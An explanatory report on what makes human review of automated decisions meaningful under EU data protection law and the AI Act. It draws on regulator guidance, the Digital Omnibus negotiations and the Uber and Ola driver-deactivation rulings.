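# Meaningful human review of automated decisions about liberty and livelihood

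## What human review of an automated decision means

Human review of an automated decision is a person's check on what a computer system has proposed or decided about someone else. Many laws treat a decision differently once a person has checked it, and some give people a right to demand the check. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, a judge keeps a man in jail until his trial, and a legal aid office turns away a tenant facing eviction. In each case, a computer recommended the outcome, and somebody looked at the recommendation on a screen and clicked "approve". It is hard to say what that person must have done for the click to count as a review.

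The computer system used in such a case, here called the tool, can be anything from a table of points to a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Its output may be a score, a rank, a recommendation, a summary or the final decision itself. The reviewer is the person who checks the output or the resulting decision, and a reviewer who departs from the output overrides it. The tool's sophistication matters less than one might expect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data.

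### Three legal jobs

The click may have to do any of three legal jobs, and each makes its own demands.

In data protection law, human review helps determine which rules apply. The European Union and the United Kingdom have special rules for solely automated decisions, which have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and involve no meaningful human contribution. This is a threshold test, because enough human involvement takes a decision outside those rules. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by London's public-sector innovation office LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, lists the rights that come with solely automated decisions: to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the result. So the borrower loses the protection of those rules if the bank can show that its employee meaningfully reviewed her file. Other duties often still apply, as LOTI and Shoosmiths point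 out, but in a threshold test a generous definition of review usually benefits the organisation.

Review on request reverses the interests. The borrower has already been refused, and the law entitles her to have a person reconsider the decision. She wants a demanding definition of review because a perfunctory second look would not help her. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text for organisations that use algorithms, distinguishes the two situations. It was written for the threshold test, but the authority considers most of its advice relevant to later intervention too.

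An oversight duty requires whoever builds or uses an automated tool to design and staff it so that people can understand, correct or stop it. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The duty applies even if nobody has complained and no particular decision is wrong.

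The same act can satisfy one of these and fail another. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why by distinguishing two causal roles. If no refusal letter can leave the bank until an employee clicks, they call the employee a gate, because the process cannot finish without her. Someone who watches a process that would run without them, and who can step in, is a switch. A gate who approves everything by reflex is part of the decision but oversees nothing. Her part might still be enough under the bare wording of a rule against "solely" automated decisions. European guidelines reject a token gesture, as the Dutch authority notes, so the reflexive click ought to fail the threshold test too, but that conclusion depends on interpreting the rule beyond its bare wording.

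In the reverse case, the bank's refusals go out automatically while a trained team watches for malfunctions and can shut the tool down. This arrangement might well meet an oversight duty, but every refusal would still be solely automated. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) makes a similar legal argument. The AI Act's duties concern how companies design and deploy a system, so a company can comply with them and still make a decision that counts as automated under data protection law.

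Suppose a loan officer reads the whole file, telephones the borrower's employer and then refuses the loan. Her review very probably meets the threshold for meaningful human involvement. If another law lets the borrower demand reconsideration, her careful review does not satisfy that right, because nobody has yet heard the borrower's response to the refusal.

People in this field use "meaningful" in at least two ways. The EDPS, which disclaims any legal interpretation, defines meaningful oversight by its result, as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. That suits an oversight duty, where one can compare a thousand decisions made with reviewers to a thousand made without. It works poorly as a threshold test, because a reviewer who studies one file and agrees with a correct output has improved nothing, yet most people would say that she reviewed it. The Dutch authority works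 mainly from the conditions under which a person decides, such as information, time and authority, which an outsider can at least check in a single case.

### The path of a decision

All three cases follow roughly the same route, and a person can enter it at any point. The table traces the loan.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The application and credit history go into the tool | Correct a mistake, add a missing fact |
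| Output | The tool produces a score or recommendation | Form an opinion before seeing it |
| Reviewer | An employee looks at the output and perhaps the file | Accept, override, ask for more, refer upwards |
| Decision | The bank refuses and the refusal takes effect | Confirm it as a second, independent reviewer |
| Notice | A letter tells the borrower | Write the reasons and explain how to object |
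| Challenge | The borrower disputes the refusal | Reconsider the case afresh and reverse it |

The Dutch authority considers a reviewer's position weakest when they enter late and see only the finished output, especially if nobody can tell how the tool arrived at it. By then the decision has more or less been made. A reviewer who enters earlier can catch errors that someone who sees only the score later would miss. The authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary sum into an enormous one, which an algorithm may treat as a sign of fraud but a person would see as a typing error.

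The order in which reviewers see information also matters, because people tend to stick with what they see first. One remedy the authority suggests is having reviewers decide some cases before they see the tool's output, then comparing their decisions with it.

Meaningful review also depends on which files reach a reviewer. If the legal aid office's staff read only the applications that the tool marks as doubtful, nobody reads the ones it rejects with high confidence, and the tenant's application would go unread however good the reviewers were. The Dutch authority proposes also giving reviewers randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select.

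Some people who matter to oversight never handle the individual case. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, where somebody corrects or blocks a single output, from systemic oversight, where somebody studies results over weeks and redesigns or retrains the tool. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. Systemic oversight does little for a borrower who has already been refused and mostly helps later borrowers. But only someone who sees many cases together could discover that the tool refuses, say, too many applicants from one district.

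### Six questions to put to any case

Definitions of review differ from one law to the next, and so do the tools. The same six questions make them comparable:

1. What triggers the rule?
2. When does the review happen?
3. What authority and independence does the reviewer have?
4. What evidence does the reviewer see beyond the output?
5. How much time and skill are available?
6. What record or reasons does the review leave?

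The trigger for human review may be the subject of the decision (credit, detention), the kind of tool, the absence of a human being, or a request from the person affected. The choice of trigger often determines the outcome before anyone examines the review. Legal aid offices, for instance, triage applicants by eligibility, urgency or type of case to work out who gets help and how much. If a rule applies only to decisions with significant effects and a tool puts a tenant at the bottom of a waiting list, the office could argue that nobody has made a "decision" about her, however long she waits.

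Human review can happen before or after a decision takes effect. The EDPS concentrates on review beforehand, because a person can then still prevent the harm. Afterwards, a reviewer can only undo the harm, if that is possible.

Reviewers may have formal authority to change a decision but be kept from using it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which got different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result throughout, but according to the EDPS, some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited them from using it. Independence is a separate matter. Baum and Laux see a real conflict when one person both operates a process and oversees it, because she is checking something she is part of. Where nobody else is available on the front line, they propose putting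 a structurally independent overseer at a higher level.

A reviewer who sees only a score can do little more than trust or distrust it. To disagree for a reason, she needs information the tool did not have or did not weigh. The Dutch authority gives the example of an empty address field, which may look suspicious to an algorithm when the person in fact has a protected address. It says a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other information is relevant. But asking for more information intrudes on people, and the extra facts may also bring in the reviewer's own prejudices.

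Nobody has found a number of minutes that makes a review meaningful, and the Dutch authority says no ideal unit of time exists. But the time allowed can be roughly compared with the time the same decision would take by hand. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift. Targets can undo the benefit of such limits. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many passed them through without checking them properly, under internal targets that rewarded volume. A good test of a reviewer's skill is the Dutch authority's question of whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm.

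Records allow an outsider to answer the other questions. The EDPS checklist has organisations log every override and audit a sample of decisions, with 10% as an example. If the bank's employees override one output in a thousand, the tool may be very good, or the employees may be approving outputs without checking them. The checklist also includes planting simulated errors, where this harms nobody, and measuring how accurately and quickly operators respond. This is a far better way to tell the two apart than counting overrides. A log is of little use to the person affected without reasons, because the borrower cannot contest "score too low" unless she learns what lowered her score.

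### Automation bias and the two kinds of error

Most of these questions arise from automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output even when available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people feel, so it would be wrong to assume that every reviewer simply approves the tool's output. Some people make the opposite mistake, distrusting a tool that is more accurate than they are and overriding it when they should not.

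The decision itself can be wrong whether it is a grant or a refusal. A lender may approve a loan for someone who will not repay it, or refuse one to someone who would have. A court may release a defendant who will not return to court, or jail one who would have. A legal aid office can make both errors, since on a fixed budget it may help someone who does not qualify and then have nothing left for someone who does.

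Wrongly lenient decisions are easier to detect than wrongly harsh ones. A bank records an unpaid loan and a court records a missed court date, but a borrower who was refused a loan cannot prove that he would have repaid it, and a man in jail cannot show that he would have turned up. A reviewer therefore mostly hears about decisions that were too lenient. If she overrides a recommendation to detain and the man disappears, everybody will know that she went against the tool, but if she had approved the detention, nobody could have shown that she was wrong. The EDPS lists the fear that the recommendation will turn out to have been right among the reasons why people who are free to override do not.

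Mistakes do more harm when they affect liberty or livelihood, largely because so much of the damage happens before anyone corrects them. A court can release a man after three weeks, but it cannot give him back those weeks, and he may have lost his job in the meantime. The tenant's eviction hearing will go ahead even if her appeal against the legal aid office is still undecided. Money wrongly taken is easier to return. The EDPS makes the same point about systems that pick out people for arrest, because a suspect whom officers release after a human assessment has already suffered the arrest.

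That is a strong argument for review before a decision takes effect, and for the second independent reviewer whom the EDPS checklist includes for high-stakes decisions. But careful review is slow, and the defendant may be in jail while two people read his file. Whether the extra scrutiny helps him depends on what happens to him during the review. If he is held until it is finished, a more thorough review keeps him in jail longer, while releasing him in the meantime shifts the risk to the court and the public.

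## The GDPR rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, largely determines whether the bank employee's click counts as a review. The article restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and most of the difficulty is in interpreting "solely".

### From Article 15 to Article 22

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind the GDPR rule to France's data protection law of January 1978, which barred court decisions that judged a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU turned this into a general right in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 covered decisions with legal or significant effects that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their creditworthiness, reliability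 or performance at work.

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, examined the European Commission's preparatory work for the directive and found two reasons for requiring a human. The person affected should be able to contest the decision, and the organisation should remain answerable for it. Both reasons still matter for Article 22, which replaced Article 15 of the directive when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Article 22 mentions profiling but also applies to automated decisions made without it.

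### The parts of the rule

Article 22 covers a decision only if it is based solely on automated processing and either has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo gives the examples of a cancelled contract and a refused social benefit. Similarly significant effects are harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting "without any human intervention". The borrower from the previous section is therefore covered, but it is much less certain that the tenant on the legal aid waiting list is.

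An organisation may make such a decision by machine only under one of three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself contain "suitable measures", which the GDPR does not list. Article 22(4) allows these decisions to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

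The result is that the law asks for a human being at two quite different moments, or at neither.

| Decision | Person involved beforehand? | What Article 22 gives the person affected |
|---|---|---|
| No legal or similarly significant effect | Not required | Nothing |
| Significant effect, meaningful human involvement | Yes | Nothing further |
| Significant effect, solely automated, by contract or consent | No | Human intervention on request, a hearing of their view, a way to contest |
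| Significant effect, solely automated, authorised by law | No | Whatever safeguards that law contains |
| Significant effect, solely automated, no exception | No | A ban on the decision |

Lawyers disagreed about whether people had to invoke Article 22(1), because it is worded as a right. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, read it as a prohibition that binds organisations even if nobody complains. Lazcoz and de Hert report that district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam followed that reading. The EU's Court of Justice also adopted it in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The prohibition reading is more useful to the borrower, because she can hardly invoke a right against a tool she does not know about.

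### What counts as human involvement

The text of the GDPR does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. It defines profiling but not "solely", "human intervention" or "decision". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whose critique Lazcoz and de Hert discuss, warned that organisations could use a nominal reviewer to escape the rule. They relied on a 2014 judgment about credit reports, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

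The Working Party dealt with the problem in its WP251 guidelines, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), reproduces this central passage.

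To count, the oversight must be meaningful and carried out by somebody with "the authority and competence to change the decision", who should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing begins.

WP251 gives an example of a decision that is not solely automated. A tool produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a human being reviews it and takes account of other factors in the final decision. A bank employee who only rereads a borrower's score and the figures behind it does not meet this description, because she has considered no other factors. She would meet it if she also took account of the better-paid job the borrower started last month.

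"Actual influence on the result" is the least clear of these phrases, because a diligent reviewer changes nothing when the tool is right. The sensible reading is that the reviewer must have been able and willing to change the result, and nobody can tell from the results alone whether she was.

The European Data Protection Board endorsed the guidelines in May 2018. They do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam District Court has since adopted their test, under which a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human intervention. Lazcoz and de Hert welcome this, but they wonder whether "meaningful" resolves the dispute or is just another vague word.

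### What two regulators would check

The Dutch and Spanish authorities have both tried to turn "meaningful" into questions that an organisation can answer. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced its finished guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Companies, government agencies, foundations and academics had commented on the consultation draft, which the previous section drew on. The guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance.

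Each heading calls for different evidence. For people, an inspector could give reviewers some files with the output removed and see how well they assess them. For technology and design, the inspector can use the system to check whether it is clear, since the authority says an unclear system can affect the outcome. For process, the inspector can time the review from when the file reaches the reviewer. For governance, the bank would have to name someone responsible for the review and show that this person checks whether it works.

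The guidance consists of questions and examples and sets no minimum standard. It doesn't cover when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly, so it offers little help to an organisation that is unsure whether Article 22 covers it. The authority planned to address both points later.

The Spanish criteria focus more on the individual reviewer. The AEPD recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence, and gives examples that make several of these easy to test.

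*Authority* means that the reviewer's job allows her to change the outcome. In an example from the AEPD, a prisoner applies for parole with a report that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. A judge decides, and a prison officer has to carry out the decision. The officer cannot change the prediction or the ruling, so his involvement does not count as meaningful human review, however conscientious he is. An inspector can check whether a reviewer has authority from job descriptions and software permissions. Whether the judge does more than adopt the prediction is a separate question.

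*Competence* is the ability to evaluate the decision and the tool. For an automated diagnosis, Spain's AEPD expects the reviewer to be a health professional in the relevant specialty, because a doctor from another field could not make an informed challenge to the result. WP251 does not specify whether "competence" means skill or legal power, and the AEPD usefully treats the two separately.

*Independence* is harder to document. The AEPD mentions organisations that limit how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and reviewers who are disadvantaged for disputing them. A written quota would be clear evidence of such a limit. Another pressure the AEPD lists, reluctance to question a system because the organisation has invested in it, would be far harder to prove.

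*Diligence* concerns whether reviewers actually use their powers. People may defer to the system and question it very rarely or never, so the AEPD calls for continuous review of the process and, in some cases, more than one supervisor.

*Capacity* covers the opportunity, information, resources and time to act. Some decisions take effect too quickly for anyone to intervene, as when a system stops a passenger from boarding a flight. The information should include the individual's data, how the organisation collected it, the model's assumptions and the context the system left out.

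The AEPD calculates that a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute, assuming an eight-hour day with no other duties. Time is the only criterion that an outsider can apply with just a staffing plan, but it catches only the worst cases. A workload of three pages a minute would pass as physically possible but leave little time for thought.

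The two sets of criteria are better for identifying sham reviews than for confirming real ones. A review fails them if the reviewer lacks the power to change the outcome, but a reviewer with the power, training and time may still approve the decision by reflex.

### The reward for adding a reviewer

Suppose two lenders use the same tool. The first lets the tool decide alone and relies on the contract exception. It must tell applicants that it makes automated decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and offer human intervention and a way to contest a refusal. The second lender has an employee approve each refusal. If her involvement counts as meaningful, these duties do not apply to the second lender, at least in the form that Articles 13 to 15 and 22 impose for automated decisions.

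The second lender therefore gains financially from having the reviewer. With 10,000 refusals a year and 30 seconds for each, her reviews take about 83 hours, or two working weeks. WP251 forbids this, since an organisation must significantly increase human involvement to escape the prohibition. But the borrower cannot tell whether the lender has done so. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that people have no individual right to be told about the human in the loop who takes their case out of Article 22. The impact assessment should describe her role, but the lender writes it, and the GDPR does not require the lender to publish it.

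The arrangement is not always bad for the borrower, since a competent person who reads her file before the refusal may help her more than a right to complain afterwards. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the researcher Reuben Binns, who sees two defects in review on request. Such review puts the burden on the people affected, who do not all have the resources to mount a challenge. It also directs reviewers towards people whom the tool wrongly refused and away from those it wrongly accepted, because people who are granted a loan do not appeal.

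Article 22's single cut-off is a problem because slightly more human involvement in a decision can remove all the rights a borrower has when the decision is solely automated, leaving her with a review whose quality she cannot check. If everyone could contest a significant decision, whether or not an employee had approved it, lenders would gain much less from a shallow review.

### Whether anyone can enforce it

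Lazcoz and de Hert call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right" that has followed the fate of its predecessor, Article 15. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave had found that Article 15 was rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented. Another scholar, Maja Brkan, compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because its exceptions are so broad. By 2022 neither provision had been central to a case before the Court of Justice, and national rulings were scarce. Because the people affected also cannot see the reviewer, those with the strongest reason to sue are the least likely to know that they can.

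Some of this is now out of date. The Court of Justice ruled on Article 22 for the first time in SCHUFA, and Dutch courts have scrutinized ride-hailing companies' claims that people were involved in their decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records this as a case under Article 22 and the GDPR's information duties. The fine makes it hard to keep calling Article 22 unenforceable.

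The fine is weaker evidence about token review. It concerned suspensions and deactivations that software carried out, so the authority did not have to decide how much a reviewer must do. Uber disputes the decision and plans to appeal, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber also says it ended the practices in 2021 and 2022. If so, the penalty came at least four years too late to help any driver who lost work.

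Courts can sometimes rule on automated systems without relying on Article 22. In 2020 the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used to detect benefit and tax fraud. The court applied the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and declined to decide whether the system made automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. It treated the significant effect of a risk report on the person as one factor in its assessment. A claimant who relies on the right to private life does not have to prove anything about the human reviewer, but she can use it only where the interference with private life is serious enough.

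Lazcoz and de Hert answer the charge by proposing to stop relying on the individual. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply with its principles, and Lazcoz and de Hert treat human intervention as part of that duty. The lender would have to show, both before it introduces the tool and while it uses it, that its reviewers make a difference. This puts the burden on the only party that holds the evidence, but it depends on regulators asking to see it. Lazcoz and de Hert also concede that human intervention is no panacea.

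"Unenforceable" now goes too far. "Second-class" seems fair as long as enforcement depends on regulators with many other things to do.

### Police decisions and passenger data

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, applies when police and prosecutors process data to prevent, investigate or punish crime. Its Article 11 is the counterpart of the GDPR's Article 22. Article 11(1) explicitly requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

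Article 11 has no exception for contract or consent, which would make little sense between a suspect and the police. Its minimum safeguard is also weaker, since it requires only a right to obtain human intervention, while the rights to express a view and to challenge the decision appear in the preamble. Like the GDPR rule, Article 11 does not define human intervention, and the Dutch authority's guidance covers both.

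The EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about bookings, is more specific than the GDPR. It requires each member state to run a unit that compares the records with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit must individually review every match "by non-automated means" before it passes the name on. Under Article 7(6), which Lazcoz and de Hert quote, the police or border authorities that receive the name may not take a harmful decision solely because of the automated processing, so two people should consider a flagged traveller's case before any such decision.

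The Court of Justice explained what this review involves in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, June 2022), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to Belgium's passenger-data law. The Court noted that at least five out of six people identified by the automated comparison in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be false matches.

The judgment asks a good deal of the reviewers and of the states that employ them:

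- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that practice is uniform and does not discriminate.
- Reviewers need objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes that the directive covers.
- They must also check that the automated processing itself did not discriminate.
- If the review turns up no reasonable suspicion, or gives reason to think that the processing discriminates, they may not pass the match on.
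- The unit must document the review, so that others can verify that it was lawful.
- The authorities that receive a match must give the result of the human review preference over the automated result.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention. It reasoned in part that the opacity of such systems could make it impossible to say why the program had flagged a traveller, who would then be deprived of an effective remedy.

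The judgment goes well beyond WP251, which requires a reviewer with authority, competence and the relevant data but does not specify what she should look for. The passenger-data reviewer has a question to answer (whether there is a reasonable suspicion against the traveller), a standard for answering it, and a file that others can read. The judgment sets no minimum time or staffing, so review units could still be overloaded. It interprets the passenger-data directive, so it does not bind lenders, but a court could borrow most of its requirements to help define "meaningful" review under Article 22.

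### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR. It would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It would also loosen the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. At present, if a person could make the decision just as effectively, that counts against the claim that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, that would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

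In a study described in netzpolitik.org's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. They concluded that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a human could have made the same decisions. The changes still would not have defined "solely". They might have made sham reviewers rarer, since a company that can lawfully automate has less reason to pretend that a human decides. But people would have lost review before the decision in the cases where current law requires it.

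The member states did not take this up. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was the first of several negotiating drafts. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, lists the changes to Article 22 among the amendments that the Council appeared to have removed. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped the compromise in June, and the file stalled.

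The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, in The Brussels Times, and *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, summarise what it says about pseudonymised data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting. Neither mentions a change to Article 22, which suggests that the deletion was kept, though the summaries may have left such a change out.

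The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, counts more than 1,000 amendments there, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should be ready in February. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only then, and the Commission's version of Article 22 could return in them. As of December 2026, the 2016 wording is still in force. A separate part of the package, which became law in July 2026, has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. Those requirements include the oversight duty in Article 14, which was meant to apply alongside Article 22 of the GDPR.

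## Drivers dismissed by an app: the Uber and Ola rulings

In October 2020 four former Uber drivers asked a court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to decide how much a company's staff must do before a decision stops being solely automated, a question Article 22 leaves open. Two had worked in London, one in Birmingham and one in Lisbon. Uber had closed their accounts for "fraudulent activity", which they denied. According to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*, nobody had reported the allegations to the police. The drivers' union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), said Uber had shown them none of its evidence and given them no chance to appeal.

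In response, an Uber spokeswoman told the BBC that a specialist team had manually reviewed each case before the company closed the account (The Next Web, 2020). If the court accepted this, the drivers would lose the protection of Article 22. They also wanted to know how the software had judged them, and they would lose the GDPR's clearest right to that information, which comes with solely automated decisions.

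### One procedure, two verdicts

Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud and alerted its risk team. Staff then investigated, using internal protocols and their own knowledge and experience, and Uber closed the account only if two of them agreed, according to the company. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of signs of fraud from a later case: needless detours that raise the fare, and trips that a driver accepts without meaning to complete them.

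In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found this sufficient. According to the law firm De Clercq, the judges relied on Uber's explanation and concluded that there had been meaningful human intervention before the decisions, so Article 22 did not apply.

Some reports that spring said the court had ordered Uber to reinstate drivers. That order came from a separate case about six other drivers. It was a default judgment, made because Uber had not put up a defence, so it is poor evidence of what counts as a review. Uber said it would contest the order, according to International Employment Lawyer.

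On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on the four drivers. Uber still maintained that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal manually, but the judges held that Uber had not shown this work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation used by WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*.

The court seems to have given great weight to the fact that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before closing their accounts and did not hear their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and had then decided on the basis of that conversation whether to make the block permanent.

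An employee with a fraud signal and an internal protocol knows what the software detected and what to do about it. If the signal concerns a detour, the driver may be the only person who knows that the usual road was closed. The Kraków staff may have looked at other records, but they did not have the driver's explanation.

Uber's claims about the team's skill also carried less weight on appeal. The district court had accepted that the team was specialised and that two employees had to agree. Those are good features, but two people can approve the same signal by reflex as easily as one can. The Court of Appeal wanted to know what the staff had contributed.

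Uber lost because it could not prove that employees in Kraków had reviewed each file carefully, but the ruling doesn't establish that any of them were careless.

The court did not list the evidence it would have accepted, but its reasoning suggests that notes of calls with drivers, or cases in which a driver's explanation had prevented deactivation, would have helped Uber. Figures on how many flagged drivers the team had cleared would presumably have counted as well. But requiring a conversation in every case would be a mistake. A careful reviewer can sometimes clear a driver from trip records alone, and a company has some reason not to tell a real fraudster what gave him away. A phone call can also be meaningless if the employee has already made up her mind.

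### Who had to prove it

In 2021 the drivers had carried most of the burden of proof. They also challenged the way Uber's software matched them with passengers, and they lost on that point because they had not adequately explained why it affected them significantly (EU Law Analysis, 2021). ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers get their data, complained in Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* that drivers had to prove a company had subjected them to automated decisions before they could demand any information about those decisions. The complaint seems fair, since the company holds the proof.

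On appeal, Uber had to substantiate its account of the review. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden law professor's site, raise the question of whether this partly reversed the burden of proof, and cite the article of the Dutch procedural code that allocates it. The change may be more modest, since the drivers had disputed that a real review took place and only Uber knew what its staff had done.

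For a driver, the evidence a court requires matters more than the wording of the test. Both courts were looking for meaningful human intervention, but the first accepted a description of the procedure, while the second asked for evidence that it had worked that way for these drivers.

### Ola's deductions

Drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company based in India, won part of a linked case in 2021. The district court examined Ola's systems separately. Ola kept an earnings profile of each driver, searched for irregularities and assigned trips by algorithm. The judges accepted that these systems influenced how drivers behaved, but found that the drivers had not proved a legal or similarly significant effect.

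The court treated penalties and deductions differently. Ola's system could automatically cut a driver's pay for a ride it classified as invalid. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge this was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The finding entitled them to the safeguards for such decisions.

A deduction for a single ride is small, but it changes what the company owes for work the driver has already done, so it looks much more like a legal effect than a profile does. Ola also had no review team to cite.

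Under the 2021 rulings, a driver who lost part of a fare could rely on Article 22, but a driver who lost all his income from the app could not, because two employees had approved his dismissal. The appeal removed this anomaly. According to Ekker, quoted in TaxiPoint, the Court of Appeal classed several of the two companies' processes as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts.

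### An explanation, eventually

The drivers who won in 2023 gained a right to the information they had asked for, but they did not get their accounts back. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four Uber drivers succeeded, and the fourth lost because he had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse his request.

According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three appeal rulings, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The judges replied that secrecy might justify withholding some details, but not everything.

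Metikoš welcomes this but criticises the court for applying the right only to fully automated decisions. If Uber had proved that its staff properly reviewed the decisions, the drivers could not have used this provision to learn anything about the software that flagged them. Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading, with good reason, because drivers need to know why the software flagged them whether or not an employee then agreed with it.

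In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers what the Court of Appeal had ordered, and that it owed them €584,000 in penalties, equivalent to 146 days at €4,000 a day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent more details of the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part. The judge thought that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. ADCU supported the case, but its account quotes her directly.

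### What the 2026 fine leaves open

The Dutch regulator's fine of August 2026 concerned the same company and some of the same years, but it came from a different complaint, which a French human rights organisation had made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, the fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found no human involvement in any of these types of deactivation.

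That list does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, the subject of the 2023 ruling. Uber told Reuters that it never permanently closed accounts for fraud without human review. It also denies automating permanent closures for low ratings, which it says affected only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. The 2023 judgment is therefore still the better guide to what a reviewer must do.

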